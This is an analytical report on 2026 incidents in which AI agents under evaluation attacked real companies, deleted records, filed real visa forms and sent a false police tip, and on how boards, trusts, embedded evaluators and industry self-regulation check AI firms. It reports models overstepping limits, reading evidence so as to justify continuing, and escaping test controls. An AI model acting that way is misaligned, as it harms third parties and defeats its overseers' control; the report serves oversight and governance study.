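- Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name matched that of the fictional target. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the company was real, and it carried on anyway.
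- Mythos 5 published harmful software, which ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. It then used what it had gained to enter a security company's systems.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

In July, Anthropic described these cases as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had apparently believed that the real systems were part of the exercise. It revised this view on 9 September, after researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from various points in the incident with altered evidence. Clearer evidence that the systems were real hardly changed the model's behaviour, and only unambiguous proof made it stop. Anthropic now thought that its models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and had pursued their task recklessly.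 It regretted relying so heavily on what the models said they believed.

The later analysis also found that the research model that had stopped usually kept attacking when researchers reran it, so its earlier restraint may have been luck. The September summary added that Opus 4.7 had deleted some of the real company's records, which the July account had not mentioned.

Anthropic also found a fourth break-in, from January, that its first search had missed. It had gone unnoticed for about seven months, and Anthropic found it only while gathering records for METR's outside investigation. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, of which Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found nothing else as severe.

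The company had not found signs of misbehaviour this serious in its checks before release. In a simulation of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. This is a large improvement, but few companies would accept that rate from a human security tester. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so they might behave better in a real system.

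*Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that by 31 August Anthropic had built a tool that detects and blocks attempts to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic found that its new blocking tools reliably caught the behaviours seen in the incidents. But a separate monitor, which looks for sabotage and recklessness after the event, would have missed Mythos 5's behaviour.

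### The British government's test

The UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the British government, had a similar problem with Mythos 5. It reported on 4 August that the model had gone beyond its permitted task in nine of 43 runs (about 21%), affecting real people and organisations. The task was to retrieve a piece of protected data from a simulated network, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The safeguards against hacking that Anthropic uses on its general-release models were off. The institute had also deliberately allowed internet access, which was its standard practice then but no longer is.

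The 21% does not estimate how often Mythos 5 would misbehave for ordinary customers, who would not ask it to hack a network without safeguards. The result shows that an outside tester can find and publish dangerous behaviour without leaving the decision to the developer. It also shows that a public body can make the same kind of mistake as a private one when containing a model.

The institute had also tested GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, it cited the institute's finding that such models were increasingly able to sustain long, multi-step hacking operations. The institute had measured this on simulated networks, and OpenAI concluded that the attack showed the same abilities in the real world.

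### The visa applications

On 9 October Anthropic disclosed a less serious set of incidents in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had submitted sensitive forms on real websites and worked around restrictions on data, among other things. Anthropic considered the effects minimal. It had told the White House and every government agency involved, but did not name the organisations publicly, partly because they had asked it not to.

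The New York Times reported that Anthropic's agents had filled out visa applications on the State Department's website and sent a false homicide tip to Philadelphia's police, according to *AI Agents Tried to Fill Out Visa Forms* (Political Wire, 2026). *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that there were 20 applications, one in May and 19 in August, and that the government had not processed any of them when they came to light. *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) attributes the applications to practice websites that failed to load.

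Twenty incomplete visa forms are a nuisance, and a false murder report could waste police time or frighten someone. The timing is more worrying than the harm, because nineteen of the applications came in August, after Anthropic had announced that test environments needed tighter controls. Its first response had focused on hacking tests, while agents doing ordinary office tasks could still reach real websites. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic later cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. This simple measure is probably effective, although tests without the live web may reveal less about how a model behaves there.

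### What employees thought in November

On 24 November Axios reported that many employees at both companies doubted their strongest internal models could be released safely. It described these models as far more powerful than the public ones and said they had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also discussing whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

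OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold models back, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The Hugging Face attack is a good example of this last point, since OpenAI never planned to release the research model behind most of it.

Employees know more about the unreleased models than almost anyone outside the firms, though they may be wrong about the danger, and the worried ones may be more willing to talk to reporters. Their doubts suggest that the repairs made over the summer had not convinced many of the people working most closely with the technology.

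### Self-correction or lucky disclosure

The companies found many of these failures themselves, but often long after they began.

| Incident | First known event | Who noticed | Public disclosure by the firm or tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face | 12 May | An OpenAI team saw early signs; Hugging Face detected the intrusion; OpenAI later traced the agents | 21 July, after ten weeks |
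| Anthropic's first three break-ins | April | Anthropic, in July | 30 July, after three to four months |
| Anthropic's fourth break-in | January | Anthropic, in August | 9 September, after about eight months |
| British test of Mythos 5 | Date not given | The UK AI Security Institute | 4 August |
| Visa applications | May | Anthropic | 9 October, after about five months |

Anthropic's conduct is the best evidence that firms can correct themselves. It looked for failures that the victims had not noticed, told the victims, and published the results within a week of finding the failures. It then replaced its first explanation with a less comfortable one and released the full record of the Mythos 5 incident so that others could check its analysis. OpenAI was also candid in August about the warnings it had missed. Both companies changed how they run tests without waiting for a new law.

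However, Anthropic began its search only because of OpenAI's announcement, which came five days after Hugging Face had gone public. OpenAI's alert of 19 July concerned its own network, so it would probably have found the agents anyway. It is less clear whether OpenAI would have told the public about an attack that the victim had missed. An automated summary in the OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026) describes OpenAI agents posting more than 18,000 messages on a German programming site, and reports that the company acknowledged failures of transparency.

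Outsiders also had little power to check the repairs. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating what the agents did, according to the copy of their summary in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that, apart from exceptions they noted, OpenAI had not removed anything important to their conclusions. But nearly all their data came from 7 to 13 July. Redwood Research explains that their agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of the company's safeguards, the quality of its own investigation and its planned repairs, so the public mostly has to take OpenAI's word that it has fixed the problem.

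METR's agreement with Anthropic was broader. It initially ran for eight weeks, covered transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and let employees share confidential information. An investigator with that much access can expose an inadequate fix but cannot require the company to make a better one.

The government had already used export controls to freeze Anthropic's models, but restricting who may use a model does not obviously stop its developer from running a dangerous test inside its own network. UVA Darden's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026) reports that, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, two members of Congress introduced a bill to give federal officials emergency authority to intervene. When on-call staff let the evaluation continue on 27 June, nobody outside OpenAI knew about the decision, so no outsider could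 question it.

The evidence supports the companies' claim that they can learn from their mistakes, but it does not show that they can contain a catastrophe, because most of the damage in these cases was reversible. Hugging Face could rebuild its servers, and the State Department could discard the visa forms.

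## Whether boards, owners and outside evaluators can restrain a firm

When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the company had a nonprofit parent and a safety committee that could halt a release, but neither stopped the tests. AI companies have been setting up such checks since 2014, and most looked impressive when announced. How well they protect against catastrophic risk depends on whether the overseers learn of a dangerous decision in time and whether management has to obey them.

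### DeepMind's ethics board

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for a reported £400 million and agreed to set up an ethics and safety board to prevent misuse of its technology. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind, told The Guardian in 2017 that as far as he knew, Google had not made the highest offer. He thought DeepMind accepted Google's offer partly because of this promise.

Hodson's *DeepMind and Google* describes a contract, the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, that apparently gave DeepMind's ethics board control of the company's core technology for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do intellectual tasks as well as a person, whenever DeepMind managed to build it. Hodson relied on an anonymous source, and DeepMind would not answer detailed questions about the contract. A second source told him that all three of DeepMind's founders sat on the board.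 The agreement therefore seems to have done more to protect DeepMind from its owner, Google, than to protect the public from DeepMind.

Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, said in January 2016 that the ethics board had convened, so far mainly to educate its members. A year later the company still refused to name the members or confirm that they had officially met. Quartz's *DeepMind now has two ethics groups* reports that another founder, Mustafa Suleyman, said the board dealt with AGI, a problem he considered 10 to 30 years away. Nick Bostrom defended the slow start, arguing that getting a board with such distant concerns right mattered more than setting it up quickly. His argument was reasonable in 2017, but a board that keeps its members and meetings secret can't reassure anyone outside the company.

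DeepMind tried a more open form of oversight at its health business, which handled patient data from British hospitals. The independent reviewers were unpaid and free to criticise the company in public. One of them, Mike Bracken, asked for the powers of a company's non-executive directors and quit in December 2017 because he thought the panel was mostly window-dressing, according to Hodson's sources. The panel's head, Julian Huppert, thought the freedom to speak made it more radical than Bracken had expected. In November 2018 Google absorbed the health business, a move the reviewers could criticise but not block, and DeepMind gave its partner hospitals three days' notice.

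DeepMind's managers also spent years negotiating for an independent legal structure, such as a partial spin-out or a legal form that nonprofits use. Google called off the talks in April 2021, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent*. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) explains that an ethics board staffed mostly with Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain. Hodson had thought the loyalty of DeepMind's staff gave Hassabis considerable power over Google. In August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive to become chairman, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026).

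There is no public record of the original board objecting to any of this. It may not have had the right to object, because its reported power covered only AGI. Such a power is hard to use because somebody has to declare that AGI has arrived, and by then the owner's ordinary business decisions, such as a merger, may already have settled who runs the laboratory.

### Google's external council

In March 2019 Google announced a council of eight outside advisers, including the philosopher Luciano Floridi and the former diplomat William Burns. According to Google's *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*, the council would meet four times that year, starting in April. It could not overrule Google, but its advice might still have been useful. In an account published by Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center (2019), one member said they had expected the group to spend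 a whole day testing a proposed policy on face recognition, and that the Google staff they had talked to seemed profoundly disturbed by what the technology could do.

Google cancelled its AI ethics council after barely more than a week (Piper, 2019, *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry*). More than 2,000 employees had signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender people and immigration, and another member had withdrawn. The employees had no formal role in the matter, but they had more influence than the council did. Google had picked the council's members itself and could dissolve it as easily as it had created it.

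### OpenAI's nonprofit board

OpenAI began as a nonprofit. In 2019 it added a commercial subsidiary to attract investors and capped their returns. The nonprofit's board kept full control, and Microsoft had no vote, though it had committed about $13 billion by 2023. The board's power was about as strong a legal check as a company can have, because the directors could dismiss the chief executive without asking any investor.

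On 17 November 2023 four of OpenAI's six directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive, explaining only that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. Within three days Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave. Many of them stood to gain from a planned share sale that the crisis had put at risk. Altman returned within five days. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board, including Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had changed his mind and signed the employees' letter.

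It is debatable how much the dismissal had to do with safety. Helen Toner, one of the four, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes, and that the directors learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. A law firm hired by OpenAI concluded that the cause was a breakdown in trust rather than concern about product safety, and that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. The board was not stopping a dangerous model, so the episode is better evidence about how much power directors have. They had a clear legal right to dismiss Altman, but they could not run a company without its staff. They might have kept more support if they had explained their decision properly.

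Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint board to approve the release of powerful models, but in 2022 Microsoft tested in India a version of its Bing search engine that used GPT-4, without waiting for the board's approval.

OpenAI then lost many of its safety researchers. In July 2023 it had promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, that would work on aligning AI much more capable than people. Both men left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former researcher, estimated that August that about half of the roughly 30 people working on the risks of AGI had left. The departures alerted the public to safety concerns, but they also meant fewer people inside OpenAI could object.

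In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan that would have ended its nonprofit's control of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, examined the plan, and in May 2025 OpenAI decided to leave the nonprofit in control. Under the restructuring that the attorneys general accepted in October 2025, the company's directors must put the mission ahead of shareholders' interests in decisions about safety and security. The nonprofit has a safety committee, led by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, but there is no well-known case of the committee overruling management. At first, almost all of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the company's board.

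The attorneys general did change one of OpenAI management's plans. Employees could not defeat the attorneys general's authority by threatening to resign, as they had with the directors in 2023.

### Anthropic's trust and founders

A trust run by outsiders, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, can elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's board, according to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before its public offering in November. The trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. In *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, Lichtenberg (2026) explains how the filing divides the votes.

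| Class of share | Main holders | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the seven founders | At most 49.9% of the general vote |
| F (one share) | A company that the founders own | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T (one share) | The trust | Elects a majority of the board |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it |

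The founders' single share keeps its 50.1% of the vote however much of their other stock they give away. If a majority of the founders can't agree on how to vote it, its votes are cast in proportion to the public's. The share disappears after 90 days with fewer than three founders remaining. Each founder also owns about 240 million ordinary shares, roughly 1.4% of the company, worth about $20 billion at the listing price. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but the remaining fifth would be worth about $4 billion per founder, leaving them with a large financial interest in Anthropic's success.

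This structure protects Anthropic from investors who want faster releases. It also means investors who thought the company was being reckless could do little except sell. Meta's shareholders are in a similar position because Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes.

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against the interests of people the company affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. This duty protects them legally if they turn down a profitable release, but it doesn't force them to do so. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce the duty, so the victims of a dangerous model could not.

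The trust is the main candidate for an effective check on the firm, but its trustees would have to learn of a danger, replace enough directors, and rely on the new board to give the chief executive an order or dismiss him. This might work in a long dispute over strategy, but it would be far too slow for a decision like the one OpenAI's on-call staff made on 27 June, when they let a hacking test continue after an alert.

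The trust has five seats but only four members: Neil Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; the former central banker Ben Bernanke; and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks this looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety. That is a fair description, but the trustees' job is to choose directors, which may require good judgement more than technical knowledge.

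Mowshowitz's other, more serious objection is that, on his reading of the filing, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. There is a case for allowing this in some form, since otherwise a few trustees could ruin the company and answer to nobody. But a chief executive with the support of the staff defeated OpenAI's board, and they had to threaten to leave to do it. Anthropic's founders and employees could apparently overrule the trust by voting.

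The trust has chosen directors, but it has had no public conflict with management. Mowshowitz also predicted from the filing that Anthropic would not slow down on its own. A month later, Anthropic delayed its next training run, so the founders were more willing to slow down than he expected. Dario Amodei announced the delay, and the trust is not known to have asked for it.

### Evaluators inside the companies

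The outside evaluators that Amodei promised to admit in September 2026 were to have much the same access as employees. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside some banks. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, explains why this could help in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Outsiders used to test mainly the finished model, shortly before release, which is too late to notice dangers that arise during training or internal use. Apollo argues that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face attack.

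METR was the first to receive this access, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six of its staff work at Anthropic using its equipment and internal tools, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions but can make them remove some sensitive information.

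METR's first big assignment was to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The equivalent of two and a half full-time people worked on it for eleven weeks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free access to its models, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

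METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4 times, possibly because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to the tests than others do.

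Anthropic's remaining promises to delay a model depend partly on whether AI progress has doubled in speed. Its public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than double. The version that METR read in private was less certain, giving a central estimate just below two and adding that the true figure might plausibly be higher (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

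This is the best example so far of what an evaluator inside a company can do. Without METR, nobody outside Anthropic would have known that the company's private estimate was so close to the threshold. But METR could not declare that Anthropic had crossed the threshold or make the company act as if it had.

The public also had to take much of METR's work on trust. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said this evidence could help other developers move faster. But METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had cut something and whether its findings depended on what was cut, and it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss.

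A committee of the British Parliament then asked about the cuts. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's British and Irish business, told the committee's chair on 4 December that the company refused to give the committee the full report. White accepted that the cuts made METR's work hard to verify. Anthropic's reason is decent, since it would be bad to publish a recipe for faster AI research, but it doesn't explain why a legislature couldn't read the evidence in confidence.

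OpenAI's version is narrower. On 12 September Altman promised employee-level access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, each works within a scope agreed with the company, which can remove confidential information from reports and ask evaluators to delay publication.

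Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which six people from Apollo will study whether models try to undermine their own safety controls or those of their successors. They will check whether training encourages this, whether tests can bring it out, whether it happens when OpenAI uses models internally, and whether a model's written reasoning would reveal it. Apollo will have the right to explain publicly what limits OpenAI placed on the work. Transluce has six weeks to judge how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

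These are useful assignments, and no law required OpenAI to offer them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed them but noted that OpenAI's announcement referred to its commitments under the White House accord, not to Altman's stronger promise. An evaluator with a fixed scope can also miss anything the company didn't think to include. OpenAI's staff had not connected the agents' message board with the July outage, so they might well have left the board out of an evaluator's assignment too.

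| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI | An American bank examiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses them | Anthropic | OpenAI | A public agency |
| What they see | Much of what an employee would | What their agreement covers | Whatever the agency asks for |
| What they may publish | Their own conclusions | Their own reports, perhaps after a delay | Very little, since examination reports are confidential |
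| What the firm can remove | Sensitive information, though METR may say so | Confidential information | Nothing |
| What happens if the firm ignores them | They can publish | They can publish | The agency can give orders and impose fines |

Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors is only partly right, because METR can tell the public more than a bank examiner can, but no government agency backs it.

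SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too small and too close to the people it examines, and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works in a building that also hosts some of them. Gyges points out that accountants with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. The criticism predates METR's November reports, which were not especially favorable to Anthropic, but it is still a good argument against relying on METR alone. However, very few people understand frontier models well enough to evaluate them, and many of those who do are friends with each other.

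Financial ties could become a bigger threat to evaluators' independence than friendships. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Accenture also helps businesses adopt AI, so a harsh report could hurt its sales. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has settled how to pay for independent evaluation, what evaluators should see or how they should report it. It gives its other evaluators less access than it gives METR, and a more limited right to publish.

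### Employees who report dangers

Employees often know about a danger before any evaluator does, but reporting it can be expensive. OpenAI used to tell departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although he estimated that the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the threat after Vox revealed it in May 2024.

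The following month, 13 current and former employees of leading AI companies published a letter asking for a right to warn the public. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report lawbreaking, while much of what worried them was legal. For example, a company that released a model after a badly designed safety test might not have broken any law.

California partly closed this gap with a law that took effect in January 2026. It protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious safety risks. They can report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, even if nobody has broken a law. Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously within the company, tell whoever made a report each month what they are doing about it, and inform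 their directors about reports at least every quarter.

The law's protection for whistleblowers has large gaps. It doesn't cover contractors, because they are not employees, or anyone who goes to a newspaper. An engineer who discovers a danger by accident may also be unprotected, because the engineer may not count as having a safety job. Senator Chuck Grassley proposed a federal law in May 2025 that would cover contractors. Anthropic's public offering helps a little, because federal law protects employees of listed companies who report that their employer has misled investors. That law might protect an employee who reported a safety claim in the company's filings that they knew was false.

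Even a well-protected employee can only raise the alarm. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI staff anonymously told Axios that they doubted their companies' strongest models could be released safely. Neither company has said that the report changed its plans.

### Which checks could stop a decision

Few of these checks could legally stop a company from acting. OpenAI's nonprofit board and safety committee can, as can Anthropic's trust through the directors it chooses. DeepMind's ethics board could have done so if it ever had AGI to control. Google's council, DeepMind's health reviewers, the evaluators and the employees could only advise or publish.

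Outsiders who are free to criticise a company usually can't give it orders, and the people who can depend on its staff, investors or founders. The clearest exception is the attorneys general, public officials who used charity law.

Publishing has some value, since METR's findings had reached Parliament within a month. A board may also restrain executives without visibly acting, if they avoid proposing things they expect it to reject. But none of these bodies is known to have prompted the most expensive acts of caution in 2026, OpenAI's pause in training and Anthropic's delay, both of which executives announced and can end.

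Anthropic's trust would face a much harder test if its directors wanted to hold back a model that the founders and staff wanted to release. In November 2023, OpenAI's board lost a similar dispute with its chief executive and most of its staff within five days.

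## How self-regulation has worked in other hazardous industries

Few of the checks inside AI companies can overrule management, but companies in other hazardous industries have sometimes restrained one another. Chemical makers, nuclear power companies, stockbrokers and aircraft manufacturers have all regulated themselves to some extent for decades, and biologists once agreed to stop a promising line of research.

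### Chemicals

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the chemical industry's reputation. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The main American trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a safety and environmental programme that all its members had to join.

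The programme's six codes contained more than 100 management practices but no targets for results. One code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", which a company could technically satisfy by using less office paper. Members graded their own progress each year, and nobody outside the company had to check. The association could expel a member that ignored the codes, but had never done so by the time King and Lenox tested whether the programme worked (*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, 2000).

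King and Lenox used data on the toxic emissions that American law requires factories to report, covering 3,606 plants and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. Then they predicted each plant's emissions from its size and type of product, and scored the plant by how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction.

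Dirtier companies were more likely to belong to the programme, and members then improved more slowly than non-members. After 1990, the yearly rate at which non-members cut emissions rose by about 11 percentage points, compared with only about two for members. Members also fell behind when King and Lenox compared companies with others in the same line of business. That difference was not statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company with its own past, partly because few companies joined or left. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look worse.

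Membership could have reduced the pressure on a company to improve. King and Lenox compare it to insurance, because a polluter could point to the programme when critics complained. In *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, Lenox (2004) also discusses free riding, in which a company benefits from the industry's better reputation without doing its share of the work.

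Simply comparing plants inside and outside the programme can't separate its effect from differences between the companies that joined and those that didn't. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to solve this using data on 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. They looked for factors that made a company more likely to join but didn't directly affect how much a particular plant polluted. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical, where local pressure over a plant in New Jersey might persuade the company to join but wouldn't directly make its Louisiana plant cleaner. If plants like the one in Louisiana then polluted more or less than similar plants outside the programme, membership was probably the cause.

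Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found that members' plants emitted 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than equivalent plants outside the programme. Since the average plant was reducing its pollution by 4% a year, membership offset about four years of reductions. The exact figure is doubtful, because they mostly found no significant effect in their draft, which used a smaller sample. But they did not find in either version that the programme reduced pollution on average.

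Responsible Care seems to have done better at preventing accidents than at reducing pollution. Estimates of the reduction range from 0.66 to 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, depending on the statistical method. This difference makes sense, since an explosion can destroy the company's own plant, while the neighbours breathe most of the pollution.

The industry eventually responded to the criticism. According to King's account for the Tuck School of Business, it changed the programme's leadership, introduced outside verification and designed a way to discipline members. King thought these changes had helped. Outside verification became compulsory in 2005, but *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) examined 821 plants and found that it had no clear effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification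 on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants. This is probably because the certifiers checked management procedures, and a company can have good procedures and still emit a lot. Lenox told the Duke Chronicle, for *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), that the industry had been getting cleaner mainly because of public pressure and greater efficiency.

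Frontier safety frameworks resemble the early version of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's program, because each developer sets its own thresholds and mostly judges its own results. The annual audits Google proposes, which would check whether a company followed its own framework, would add roughly what the chemical industry added in 2005. The audits would probably achieve more if they also measured how often the safeguards failed.

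### Nuclear power

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Until then, according to officials in the political scientist Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), each American nuclear power company had behaved like an "island unto itself". The accident convinced the companies that one badly run plant could ruin them all, and that December they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

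The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling considered the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) as a model for the oil industry and described how INPO's inspections worked in 2010. A team of about 20 people visited each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. They spent two weeks preparing, two weeks at the plant and up to two more on the report. About a third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other power companies for that one inspection. INPO matched the industry's salaries, which government agencies often can't afford to do, so it could hire people as skilled as those they inspected.

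Once a year, INPO's president met privately with the nuclear companies' chief executives and told them every site's grade, from 1 (the best) to 5. Any chief executive whose site got a 4 had to explain it on the spot. A 5 meant a shutdown, but INPO had not given a 5 since the late 1980s. Michael Morris, who ran American Electric Power, said he always knew what was going on at his company's two reactors but was less sure about some of its coal plants, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010).

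The grades also affected insurance premiums, because the industry's mutual insurer could look at them and charged the better sites less. A company that left INPO would have had to show the insurer equally good oversight, and none had ever left. American law also makes nuclear companies share the cost of a large accident at any of their plants. The nuclear writer Jack Devanney calls this a "suicide pact", and thinks the companies founded INPO because they finally noticed it.

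INPO also had the backing of a government agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). In December 1984 INPO's inspectors began reporting serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some employees were asleep on the job. The owner, Philadelphia Electric, did too little to satisfy them. INPO's concerns led the NRC to order the plant shut in 1987, and an industry panel then condemned the owner's plan for reopening it. Several top executives lost their jobs. King and Lenox quote Rees's description of the NRC as the "regulatory gorilla in the closet" to explain why INPO may have succeeded where Responsible Care did not.

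The nuclear industry's record improved greatly. American reactors ran about 60% of the time in the year after Three Mile Island and more than 90% of the time by 2010. The oil spill commission also reported far fewer emergency shutdowns and a sixfold fall in the rate of radiation accidents since the 1980s. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but researchers can't tell how much because every nuclear company joined, leaving no outsiders for comparison. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry*, from the industry's own trade body, NEI, also credits the companies and the NRC.

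Neither the NRC nor INPO's inspections prevented serious corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In 2002 workers there discovered that acid had eaten into the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving less than half an inch of metal in places. The NRC had missed the corrosion for several years, according to a statement at a U.S. Congress hearing. The watchdog group POGO had already complained in *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) that since 1984 the NRC had dropped more than half of 62 high-priority safety issues without requiring any changes. INPO is hard for outsiders to judge because it keeps its grades secret.

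In *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* (2015), James Ellis, a former head of INPO, doubts that other industries can easily copy it. He points out that power companies served different regions, used essentially the same technology and had no secrets to protect from one another. AI companies compete for the same customers, and an Anthropic engineer who helped to inspect OpenAI might learn how to train a better model. Safety was also good business for power companies because a reactor earns money only while it is running, whereas an AI developer loses money by withholding a dangerous model.

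INPO still works closely with the government, and it contributed a section to the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026.

### Finance

FINRA, the model for Hassabis's proposed AI body, has much stronger formal powers than INPO. Its predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), started in 1939, after Congress allowed brokers to regulate themselves under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). NASD merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange in 2007 to form FINRA. Almost every firm that trades securities for the public has to belong. FINRA inspects these firms and can fine them, suspend them, or put them out of the business by expelling them. The SEC approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its punishments.

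NASD's best-known failure before Madoff involved some of its most powerful members. In 1994 two outside economists found in public price data that dealers on NASDAQ, the stock market that NASD then owned, hardly ever quoted many popular shares in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, at investors' expense. Only after this discovery did the SEC, which supervised NASD, censure it in 1996 for failing to police its own market. NASD agreed to spend an extra $100 million on enforcement over five years.

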